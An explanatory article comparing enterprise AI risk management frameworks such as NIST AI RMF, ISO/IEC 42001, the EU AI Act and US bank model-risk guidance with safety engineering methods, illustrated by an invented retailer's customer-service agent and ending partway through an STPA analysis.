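# Risk management frameworks for AI in enterprises, compared with safety engineering

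## Two ways of managing risk, and an example

Enterprise AI risk management is the work an organisation does to find, assess, reduce and track the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it builds, buys or uses. Companies usually organise it around a published framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk rules in the European Union's AI Act. Safety engineering is the similar practice of designing and operating systems such as aircraft, process plants, cars and medical devices so that the risk of harm to people, property or the environment stays acceptably low.

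Accountants, auditors and bank supervisors did much to shape enterprise risk management, while safety engineering came from people who had to work out why missiles, reactors and aircraft failed. The two groups mean different things by "risk", so a company can manage it well in one sense and badly in the other.

### Enterprise risk management

Enterprise risk management frameworks for AI trace back to internal control, the checks a company uses to keep its operations effective, its reports accurate and its conduct lawful. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a US body sponsored by accounting and auditing associations, published a framework for internal control in 1992, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *COSO framework overview*. COSO added a framework for enterprise risk management in 2004. A later journal article, *COSO's Updated Enterprise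 Risk Management Framework*, describes the 2004 text as largely an expansion of the 1992 framework's risk assessment component. According to COSO, Richard Steinberg led the development of both frameworks.

COSO's 2004 definition, reproduced in ERM Academy's *COSO Enterprise Risk Management Framework*, is entirely about the company. The board and managers identify events that may affect "the entity", keep risk within its appetite, and so gain reasonable assurance that it will achieve its objectives. COSO offered this definition as suitable for any organisation. *The Midwife of Risk Management*, Smith School of Business' account of research into how COSO wrote the framework, suggests that the ambiguity made the framework easy to take up, because companies could adopt some of the prescriptions without working through all of them. An outsider therefore learns rather little about what a company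 does from hearing that it uses COSO.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a similarly general guideline, ISO 31000, in 2009. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), is meant for any type of risk in any industry, but it covers only risk "faced by organizations". ISO has since marked it for revision.

Cybersecurity supplied another part of the inheritance. Security teams already kept inventories of systems, ranked threats and rehearsed their response to incidents, and NIST had published a cybersecurity framework in 2014, nine years before its AI framework. The borrowing continues. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST listed an update of its cybersecurity incident guidelines among the next steps for handling AI incidents, as it announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Recent NIST documents use "super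 intelligence", or SI, for ordinary AI because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that name in place of "artificial intelligence", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

Banks approached AI through their work on model risk. They use statistical models to set credit limits and value portfolios, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. US supervisors issued guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". It excludes generative AI and AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text) on the ground that they are new and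 changing fast.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, addressed many of the same issues in a November 2026 framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) suggests that controls should tighten as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A safety engineer would rank the two similarly. But the OCC also tells examiners to treat AI as adding to the bank's existing operational, compliance and credit risks, so the framework is still about risk to the bank.

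### Safety engineering

Safety engineers first focused on how parts fail. From the late 1940s, US military engineers listed the ways each component could fail and traced the effects, a method now called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories, working on the Minuteman missile, instead started from an accident and reasoned back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

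An engineer who has a failure rate for each part can then calculate the failure rate of the system. Suppose a tank has two shut-off valves, and each fails to close once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if the same dirt can block both valves, the failures are not independent, and the true rate may be much closer to one in a thousand.

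Computers then took over jobs such as shutting down a reactor or applying a brake, and engineers needed to know how far they could rely on these functions to prevent accidents. They call this functional safety. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began publishing in 1998. The standard sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target range for how often the function may fail.

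System safety widens the analysis again. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). They describe safety as a property of the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and incentives, and stress that accidents can happen when no component has failed. They also object to how organisations calculate risk, because managers accept low failure probabilities without checking them, often from the manufacturer of the part, multiply them together and then ignore the tiny result.

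Kroll and colleagues argue mostly from famous disasters, such as the Challenger shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. These cases show that such accidents happen, but not how common they are, since investigators rarely study organisations that have the same bad habits but no disaster. The three approaches also overlap in time, and engineers still use all of them, because even a well-managed plant needs working valves.

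### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good, bad or both. For safety, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of standards known as Guide 51, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

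One difference between the definitions is whether a gain can count as a risk. Under ISO 31000, a company that expects an AI system to cut its wage bill can count the uncertain saving as a risk and weigh it against the uncertain losses. Under Guide 51, the saving would not count as a risk. Cost is considered afterwards, as one of several factors in deciding what level of risk is tolerable.

The two approaches also differ over whose loss matters, since enterprise risk management is concerned with an organisation's objectives and safety engineering with harm to anyone. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards has separate terms for these ideas in its glossary of risk terms. It defines risk appetite as the amount of risk an entity will accept in pursuit of value to itself, and risk tolerability as the acceptability of a risk under the current values of society.

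A defender of ISO 31000 can fairly reply that a company chooses its own objectives. If one of them is "no customer comes to harm because of our systems", and the company gives it real weight, the two definitions lead to much the same work. But nothing in the ISO 31000 definition obliges a company to adopt such an objective. The two professions do overlap, and the EU's railway agency (ERA), a safety body, lists the ISO 31000 definition in its glossary, on the page *Risk*. In their general vocabulary, *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), ISO and the IEC had already noted that risk management in the safety field concentrates on preventing and mitigating harm, and referred readers to Guide 51 for it.

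The choice of definition matters more than usual for AI because so much of the possible damage falls outside the company. The commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a particular person or firm. Its example of harm to outsiders is a terrorist who uses AI to build a biological weapon. Ordinary business use of AI also harms people outside the company, on a much smaller scale.

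### The example: a retailer's customer-service agent

The example is an invented retailer that runs an AI agent for customer service. All the figures about it are also invented. The agent handles 200,000 conversations a month. It can read customers' accounts, change their addresses and issue refunds, and it runs on a language model that the retailer bought from another company.

The company that develops and supplies the model is the provider, and the retailer that uses it is the deployer. The retailer didn't train the model and can't see inside it, but it decided to connect the model to the accounts and the refund system, and most of what can go wrong for customers depends on those connections.

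At this volume, even rare events will recur. A problem that occurs in one conversation in a million will happen two or three times a year, and one that occurs in one in 10,000 will happen about 20 times a month.

Suppose that 20 times a month an impostor persuades the agent to change a delivery address and then collects a $100 parcel that the real customer has paid for. The retailer repays every victim, so the thefts cost it $2,000 a month. Its lawyers then rewrite the terms of sale so that customers must report a missing parcel within seven days to be repaid, and half of the victims miss the deadline. The retailer's loss falls to $1,000 a month. If the objective is to limit fraud losses, the company has halved its risk, and a manager could truthfully tell the board so. But there are still 20 thefts a month, and customers who used to lose only time now lose $1,000 a month in total.

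A different measure is to have the agent send a code to the phone number already on the account before it changes an address, which stops 15 of the 20 thefts. Under the old terms of sale, the retailer's loss drops to $500, and 15 fewer customers a month have to chase a parcel. The company's exposure and the customers' fall together, as they often do. But in the company's loss figures, the only difference between this measure and the lawyers' one is that it saved a bit more.

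The basic terms apply to the same case. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people, property or the environment, which would leave out a customer's lost refund. The OPSS glossary also includes economic loss, and this wider meaning is often more useful for a customer-service agent. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, the agent may be treating a stranger as the account holder, which an engineer can design against. This system-safety definition is slightly narrower than Guide 51's "potential source of harm", and it suits software better because a language model isn't dangerous in the way a saw blade is.

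A control, or safeguard, is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as the code sent to the customer's phone. ISO 31000 defines a control more broadly, as anything that maintains or modifies risk. Under that definition, an insurance policy that repays the retailer for fraud would qualify, although it doesn't protect customers from theft. ISO 31000 also warns that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, which in this case is five thefts a month.

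The agent could also contribute to harm worse than financial loss. Because it can read accounts, a customer's violent former partner might pose as her and get it to disclose her new address. Guide 51's three parts of probability all apply. Few customers are in that position (exposure), fewer still have a pursuer who gets past the identity check (the hazardous event), and a customer whose address is disclosed may have no warning and so no chance to avoid the harm. The probability is low, but the severity is extreme. The retailer may see no effect, since it pays no refund and receives no complaint, and it may never learn that the agent played a part in the harm.

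### Reliability and safety

Engineers call a part reliable when it meets its specification for the required time under the stated conditions. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a company can have very reliable parts and still not be very safe.

A US healthcare model, which Kroll and colleagues discuss, shows how a system can go wrong without any part breaking. Its developers wanted to direct extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need. Because need is hard to measure, they used the cost of each patient's care instead. But Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried explicitly about bias, but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it.

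The specification was wrong, and this was a failure like any other, but no amount of testing the model against that specification would have exposed the fault. Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the benchmarks developers use to judge models for fairness or safety. They consider good results necessary but not enough to establish that the deployed system is safe.

The same thing could easily happen to the retailer. Suppose the identity check asks for a surname and an order number, both of which are printed on the packing slip in every parcel. A thief takes a slip from a recycling bin and asks the agent to change the address. The check accepts the details, the agent understands the request, and the database stores the new address. Each component passes its tests, and a more accurate model would only carry out the thief's request more reliably. An agent that failed in half of its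 conversations and passed those customers to a human employee would be far less reliable, but might well do less harm.

The Federal Reserve also warns in its guidance that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. A banker and a safety engineer could both agree with this warning while the banker looks for damage in the bank's accounts and the engineer looks for harm to the people affected by the decision.

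## What the main frameworks require

How far a company has to consider effects beyond its own finances depends partly on which framework it follows. The EU AI Act is a law enforced with fines, while NIST's framework is voluntary. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) distinguishes three frameworks by what they govern: the Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, NIST's framework describes the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation. Practitioners publish many tables that match the clauses of one framework to those of another. Dhiman considers some of these tables misleading because they make the frameworks look interchangeable, when an ISO certificate, for example, doesn't establish that a system complies with the Act.

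### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI. It lists outcomes to aim for and leaves the method open. The outcomes fall under four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's culture.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
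- **Measure** means testing for the risks and tracking them.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first, and then doing so.

At the retailer, the board might make the head of customer service responsible for the agent (Govern). Staff would list everyone the agent can affect, which should include both the person typing and a customer whose violent former partner is looking for her (Map). Testers would impersonate customers and count how often the agent accepted the false identity (Measure). The retailer would then decide whether to send a code to the customer's phone (Manage). NIST intends organisations to repeat this work throughout a system's life.

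NIST also lists seven qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. The system should do its job accurately and dependably, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and faults, protect privacy and treat people fairly. Outsiders should be able to find out about it and hold someone responsible for it, and users should be able to understand how it works and what its outputs mean. These qualities can conflict. If the retailer keeps a full transcript of every conversation, it can find out why the agent disclosed an address, but it also holds more private information that a thief could steal. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to make such trade-offs and how much risk to accept. A retailer that tolerates 50 parcel thefts a month could therefore follow the framework as closely as one that tolerates five.

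In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and lists more than 200 suggested actions. One risk is confabulation, NIST's term for confidently worded false output, such as a refund policy that the retailer's agent might invent. The profile gives less guidance on agents that can move money or change records, and Dhiman sees a widening gap between such agents and all three frameworks. Others have proposed a separate profile for agents, and in mid-2026 NIST was revising version 1.0 itself.

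NIST can't penalise anyone for ignoring the AI RMF. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had promoted the framework, but it remains voluntary guidance. The pressure to adopt it is indirect. According to Dhiman, US agencies increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, including in their purchasing. Colorado's original AI Act also let companies base a legal defence on the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so a company that adopted either framework for that defence would need to check whether the new law still offers it.

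In February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's framework for banks and other financial firms. It turns NIST's broad outcomes into more specific control objectives and is also voluntary.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Many companies already know the format from ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Under it, they plan their controls, apply them, check the results, correct what went wrong and repeat the cycle.

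The standard requires a risk assessment, and also an impact assessment where a system could have a large effect on individuals, groups or society. The impact assessment partly makes up for ISO's general definition of risk, which concerns the organisation's own objectives. The retailer could leave stolen parcels out of its risk assessment once customers bear the loss, but an honest impact assessment would still include them.

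Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation compares its controls with this list and must justify any that it leaves out, so two certified companies may have different controls. Another annex lists sources of risk specific to AI, such as drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier test results less reliable.

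Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against the standard, usually for three years with annual checks. To certify a retailer, an auditor confirms that it has a working procedure for assessing its AI systems, but does not establish that this particular agent is safe. The law does not require companies to follow the standard, although a company that ignores it may lose a customer who insists on a certificate.

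ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general risk guidance in ISO 31000 to AI. It can help a company carry out the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but it contains only guidance, so a company cannot be certified against it.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It bans some uses of AI, places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency for some others, and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

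A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, creditworthiness, law enforcement and migration.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must:

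1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. take account of what it learns once the system is on the market;
4. adopt measures against the risks, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the law lets the provider choose them.

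Of all these frameworks, the Act comes closest to safety engineering. It defines risk much as Guide 51 does, and the harm it addresses is to other people. It also has the strongest sanctions. A provider that fails to meet its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, a company that thinks of itself as a customer can count as a provider. For example, a retailer that builds an agent on another company's model and puts it into service under its own name can count as the provider of that agent, while the other company remains the provider of the model.

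However, Article 9 probably wouldn't apply to the example agent, even if the retailer sold to customers in the EU. Refunds and address changes are not in Annex III, so the main duty would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The agent would become high-risk if it also assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, although a wrong decision about a $200 purchase would probably do much less damage than disclosing a woman's address to a violent former partner.

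Dhiman reports that many legal scholars object to how the Act classifies systems. A system's tier depends mainly on whether its purpose is on a list, regardless of the probability and severity of harm in the particular case. The list does let a company find out its duties without first making a difficult risk estimate, and it stops the company from escaping them by making an optimistic one. But a safety engineer would still want to analyse an agent whose purpose isn't listed.

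No provider has yet had to meet the high-risk duties. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a European "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline for the AI standards, and the European Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed the postponement in November 2025. Without these standards, a provider has to work out for itself what residual risk an inspector might consider "acceptable".

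### The US bank guidance

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the revised bank guidance on 17 April 2026. It is widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2, and its 2011 predecessor is known as SR 11-7. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too.

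SR 26-2 governs models, which the Federal Reserve defines as complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition includes a model that predicts loan defaults but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The guidance recommends starting with a clear statement of the model's purpose. The bank then tests the model, validates it (checks that it performs as expected and finds its limits), and monitors it in use. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model sooner if it warns users and considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also covers models from outside suppliers and recommends "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

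Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists what the agencies removed from the 2011 text, including a review of every model at least once a year and annual approval of the bank's model policies by the board or its delegate. SR 26-2 sets no timetable for validation and replaces the board's detailed duties with a statement that banks benefit from clear roles and accountability.

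SR 26-2 also contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to comply with it. In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

The OCC has since changed how it uses that power. In August 2026 it announced a final rule that defines an unsafe or unsound practice. The stated aim is to make supervision prioritize material financial risks (OCC, 2026). The OCC's accompanying instructions direct examiners to put those risks ahead of concerns about policies, process, documentation and "other nonfinancial risks" (OCC, 2026). The OCC will also generally let a bank fix its deficiencies before taking enforcement action. A bank that keeps a poor list of its models but is unlikely to suffer a large loss therefore has less to fear from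 the OCC. Harm to customers that costs the bank nothing could also get less attention, unless it breaks a consumer protection law or another legal duty.

#### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents but still covers other kinds of AI. For the excluded systems, the agencies expect a bank to determine the controls through its own risk management and governance practices.

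The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* defends the removal of rules that didn't fit language models but considers the failure to replace them dangerous. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule, although supervisors called it guidance. This implies that banks shouldn't take much comfort from the "guidance" label now. The comparison is a bit weak, because SR 26-2 includes an explicit promise about non-compliance that Sullivan & Cromwell did not find in SR 11-7. The piece's prediction that examiners will ask about generative AI anyway is more convincing.

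Regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described further efforts by regulators to contain the risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

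The OCC's examiner framework of 4 November covers much of what SR 26-2 left out. It has 16 components, including permitted use, privacy, testing and internal audit, and applies mainly to generative AI and agents. It creates no new duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most banks will probably still read it closely, since it shows what an examiner may look at.

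When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised to request information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. No such request appears in the OCC's list of bulletins up to 2 December (OCC, 2026) or its list of news releases, including joint releases, up to 4 December (OCC, 2026). The agencies did ask for comments in September on proposed guidance about risks from outside suppliers, and extended the comment period in November.

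### Legal force and numerical limits

| Framework | Legal force | What it governs | Numerical limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 and Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | The organisation's risk work on each system | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | The organisation | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | The organisation | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Binding law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The high-risk system | None; the provider sets test thresholds |
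| SR 26-2 | Guidance that supervisors can't enforce | The model | None; the bank sets performance thresholds |
| OCC examiner framework | Aid for examiners; no duties for banks | Each use of generative AI or agents | None |

None of the frameworks has an equivalent of the failure targets in IEC 61508. The $30 billion figure in SR 26-2 refers to the size of the bank, not to how often a model may fail. Such targets would be hard to write into a framework that has to cover both a tool for sorting job applications and a refund agent. But a company that chooses its own limit can choose one that its system already meets.

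### Making an inventory

The frameworks differ in wording but lead to much the same first steps. A company lists its AI systems, sorts them by importance, names an owner for each and keeps records. The AI Act doesn't generally require a company to list all its AI, but a company has to know which systems it has before it can tell which are high-risk.

Finding every AI tool in use is hard. A retailer that checks its purchase records will find the customer-service agent, but it may miss the free chatbot that an employee pastes customers' complaints into. American Banker's opinion piece suggests that banks look for browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer versions of AI tools. It adds that a bank with a policy against unapproved tools also needs evidence that people follow it.

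The company then has to decide what counts as one entry. Suppose the retailer uses the same language model for customer service and for drafting advertisements. A single entry for the model would hide the fact that the customer service tool can disclose home addresses, which is much more serious than writing a bad slogan. Each use should therefore have its own entry, which also records the underlying model. Otherwise the retailer may not notice that a faulty update from the provider could disrupt both uses at once. The Federal Reserve similarly says banks should consider model risk in aggregate, because several models may share data, assumptions or methods and fail together.

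Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank may write down before it deploys an agent. The same headings suit the retailer:

| Heading | Entry for the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| Designed to do | Answer questions about orders, change delivery addresses, issue refunds of up to $200 |
| Not designed to do | Offer credit, or discuss an account with anyone except its holder |
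| Who can start it | Anyone who opens the chat window on the website |
| Data it can access | Names, home addresses, order histories |
| Actions it can take | Change an address or issue a refund without human approval |
| When a person steps in | Refunds above $200; the head of customer service can suspend the agent |

The entry is useful even before anyone does a formal analysis. It shows that anyone can start the agent and that the agent can read home addresses, which together create the most serious hazard in the system.

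The owner should be an individual. American Banker's piece proposes that banks test whether they can immediately name a person, rather than a committee, who is accountable for each agent in a critical process. The retailer can name its head of customer service, but it must also give her the authority to suspend the agent. If only the IT department can switch it off, she will be accountable for something she doesn't control.

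### Sorting systems into tiers

No company can examine every AI tool with the same care, so tiering directs the most testing and review to the systems that matter most. The result depends heavily on how the company judges which systems matter.

SR 26-2 ranks models by "materiality", which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than keep the model on its list of models, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

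SR 26-2 doesn't apply to retailers and would exclude the agent anyway, but a retailer could easily use its method. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 refunds a month at an average of $40, or $400,000 in total, and a forecasting model guides $20 million of stock orders a month. By exposure, the forecasting model is 50 times as important. The agent also doesn't help the retailer meet a regulatory requirement or manage a financial risk, so it might well end up in the lowest tier.

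The OCC's factors, by contrast, put the agent in the top tier. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may consider, among other things, the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, how it affects customers, and the system's autonomy, data sensitivity and scope of permissions. The agent acts without approval and handles home addresses. The retailer may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it can't take back an address once a pursuer has it. The forecasting model only makes suggestions, which a human buyer checks before ordering, and its mistakes mostly leave the retailer with unsold coats. The retailer may want to keep the forecasting model in the top tier as well, to protect its own finances.

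If the company scores the agent on each factor and averages the scores, good scores for explainability or financial impact can offset the fact that a disclosure is irreversible. A safer rule is to put a system in the top tier if any one consequence is severe enough, regardless of its other scores. This will put more systems in the top tier and leave reviewers less time for each.

Tiering also happens early, when the company knows least about the system, and the person filling in the form may want to launch it. A low tier means less testing, which makes the company less likely to discover that the tier was wrong. The retailer can reduce this problem by having someone outside the project confirm the tier, and by reassessing it whenever the agent changes. The OCC's framework suggests a fresh assessment after any material change. For example, raising the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 leaves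 the language model unchanged but lets an impostor steal ten times as much in one conversation.

In safety engineering, a higher tier can impose a stricter performance target as well as more checking. An engineer who assigns a shut-off function to a higher safety integrity level has to show that it will fail less often. When the retailer moves its agent to the top tier, the agent gets more reviews, approval from more senior staff and more documentation, but none of the frameworks sets a limit on how many addresses it may disclose to the wrong person.

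## Finding what can go wrong

The retailer's agent gets more reviewers in a high tier, but they still have to work out what to look for. Companies usually start from a list of known risks, discuss it in a workshop and record the results in a risk register. Safety engineers start from a description of the particular system and go through it piece by piece, which takes longer and can reveal different problems.

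### Lists, workshops and impact assessments

A risk taxonomy is a list of risk categories, such as the 12 in NIST's Generative AI Profile. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions several others, including the AI Risk Repository and a top-ten list from the software security group OWASP. Lists are quick to use, and they alert people to problems they haven't encountered themselves. But not everyone who sees "privacy" on a list will think of the violent former partner. Ziosi and colleagues also cite earlier researchers' warning that a taxonomy based on little data can seem more complete than it is.

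*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives a more technical list of AI hazards, modelled on the EU's list of machinery hazards. It uses "AI hazard" for a root cause, such as biased training data or a poor choice of model, and sorts these causes by the stage of the system's life at which they arise. The initial list was meant for a power-grid application and mainly covers deep neural networks. A retailer that buys its model could do little about many of these causes, because they arise while the provider is building the model.

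Other lists are broader. Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* introduces a draft framework for boards, executives and investors to apply to the whole company rather than a single AI system. It may help a board see that AI affects its workforce or suppliers, but it won't help anyone find a fault in the refund process.

In a workshop, people who know the system discuss what might go wrong. A facilitator can add some structure by asking "what if" questions about things like timing and amounts, such as "What if the agent issues the same refund twice?" Participants can also look up past incidents, although Ziosi and colleagues note that public databases rely heavily on voluntary reports and may over-represent events that attracted attention. The companies that supply the most advanced models don't appear to be much more systematic. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis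 for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

An impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on these assessments for AI systems. IEEE 7010 requires organisations to identify people affected indirectly as well as directly. Its list for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused. This seems a waste, because a domestic violence charity would probably have raised the problem of the former partner at its first meeting with the retailer.

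In red-teaming, people try to make the system misbehave. This can expose behaviour that no one at the workshop predicted, but testers only see what they manage to provoke. They may also miss harm that appears later and elsewhere, such as a refund that arrives at the wrong house a week after the conversation.

### The risk register

Companies record what they find in a risk register, usually a spreadsheet with one row for each risk. Ziosi and colleagues say it should also document the scope, the assumptions, the methods used and later changes, so that others can check it. One row for the retailer's agent might contain the following:

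| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An impostor persuades the agent to change a delivery address and collects the parcel |
| Cause | The identity check asks for a surname and an order number, and both are on the packing slip |
| Who is harmed | The customer who paid; the retailer, when it repays her |
| Control | The agent sends a code to the phone number on the account before it changes an address |
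| Residual risk | About five thefts a month |
| Assumption | Only the account holder can read the code |
| How found | Workshop and fraud reports |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Next review | In six months, or when the agent, its tools or its model changes |

Most registers also have scores for likelihood and severity. This entry is good by ordinary standards because it names the customer as a victim and states an assumption that someone can later challenge, for example by pointing out that a customer's former partner may have kept her old phone. But each row describes a single risk, and the register includes only risks that somebody has thought of.

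### Four engineering methods

Engineers use the following four methods to reduce the chance of overlooking something. All of them depend on people who know the system, but each starts from different information.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of the system's parts, functions or steps | The ways each can fail, with effects, causes and existing controls |
| Fault tree analysis | One event to be avoided | The combinations of causes that are enough to produce it |
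| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | A description of what each part of the process should do | Departures from that intention, with causes and consequences |
| STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) | The losses to be avoided, and a diagram of who or what controls what | Unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them, and safety requirements |

In an FMEA of the retailer's agent, one row would cover the identity check, which could accept a stranger, reject the real customer or fail to run. For each failure, the analyst records the cause, the effect and whatever would catch it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version for AI that also covers problems outside the model, including tool failures, such as timeouts and changed software interfaces, and organisational problems, such as unclear rules on who should step in.

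A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. Suppose the event to avoid is that a pursuer gets a customer's new address from the agent. The pursuer has to ask for the address (A), and must also either know her surname and an order number (B) or find the agent on an occasion when it skips the check (C). The event therefore occurs if

A and (B or C) = (A and B) or (A and C).

Engineers call "A and B" and "A and C" minimal cut sets, meaning combinations from which no cause can be removed without preventing the event. They can assign probabilities to these combinations, as with the shut-off valves, but even without probabilities they can see a gap in this tree. The code sent to the customer's phone isn't in it, because the retailer requires the code only before changing an address. The agent will read the address out, without asking for the code, to anyone who has an old packing slip.

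Chemical engineers developed HAZOP for process plants. A team takes each part of the design and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to what that part should do. If an agent is supposed to issue a $150 refund, "no" could mean that the customer is never paid, "more" that the agent pays $1,500, and "other than" that the money goes to someone else. This helps the team consider cases it might otherwise skip.

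STPA, a later method, is based on the system-safety idea that accidents can happen when no component has failed (Leveson, *STPA Handbook*). Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that is about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a signal that looks like touchdown. It switches off the thrusters, which would be correct on the ground, while the craft is still in the air.

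Aviation has kept its older methods alongside STPA. AIR6913, the document that brings STPA into the safety assessment of civil aircraft, describes STPA as a supplement to the existing process, according to *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025).

### STPA on the retailer's agent

The analysis begins with losses. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, find them by asking what each affected person values and then turning the answer around. The retailer's customers value their physical safety and their money, so the losses include:

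- **L1:** a customer is injured or killed.
- **L2:** a customer loses money or goods.

The retailer's own financial loss could be added as a third. Next come the hazards that could lead to these losses:

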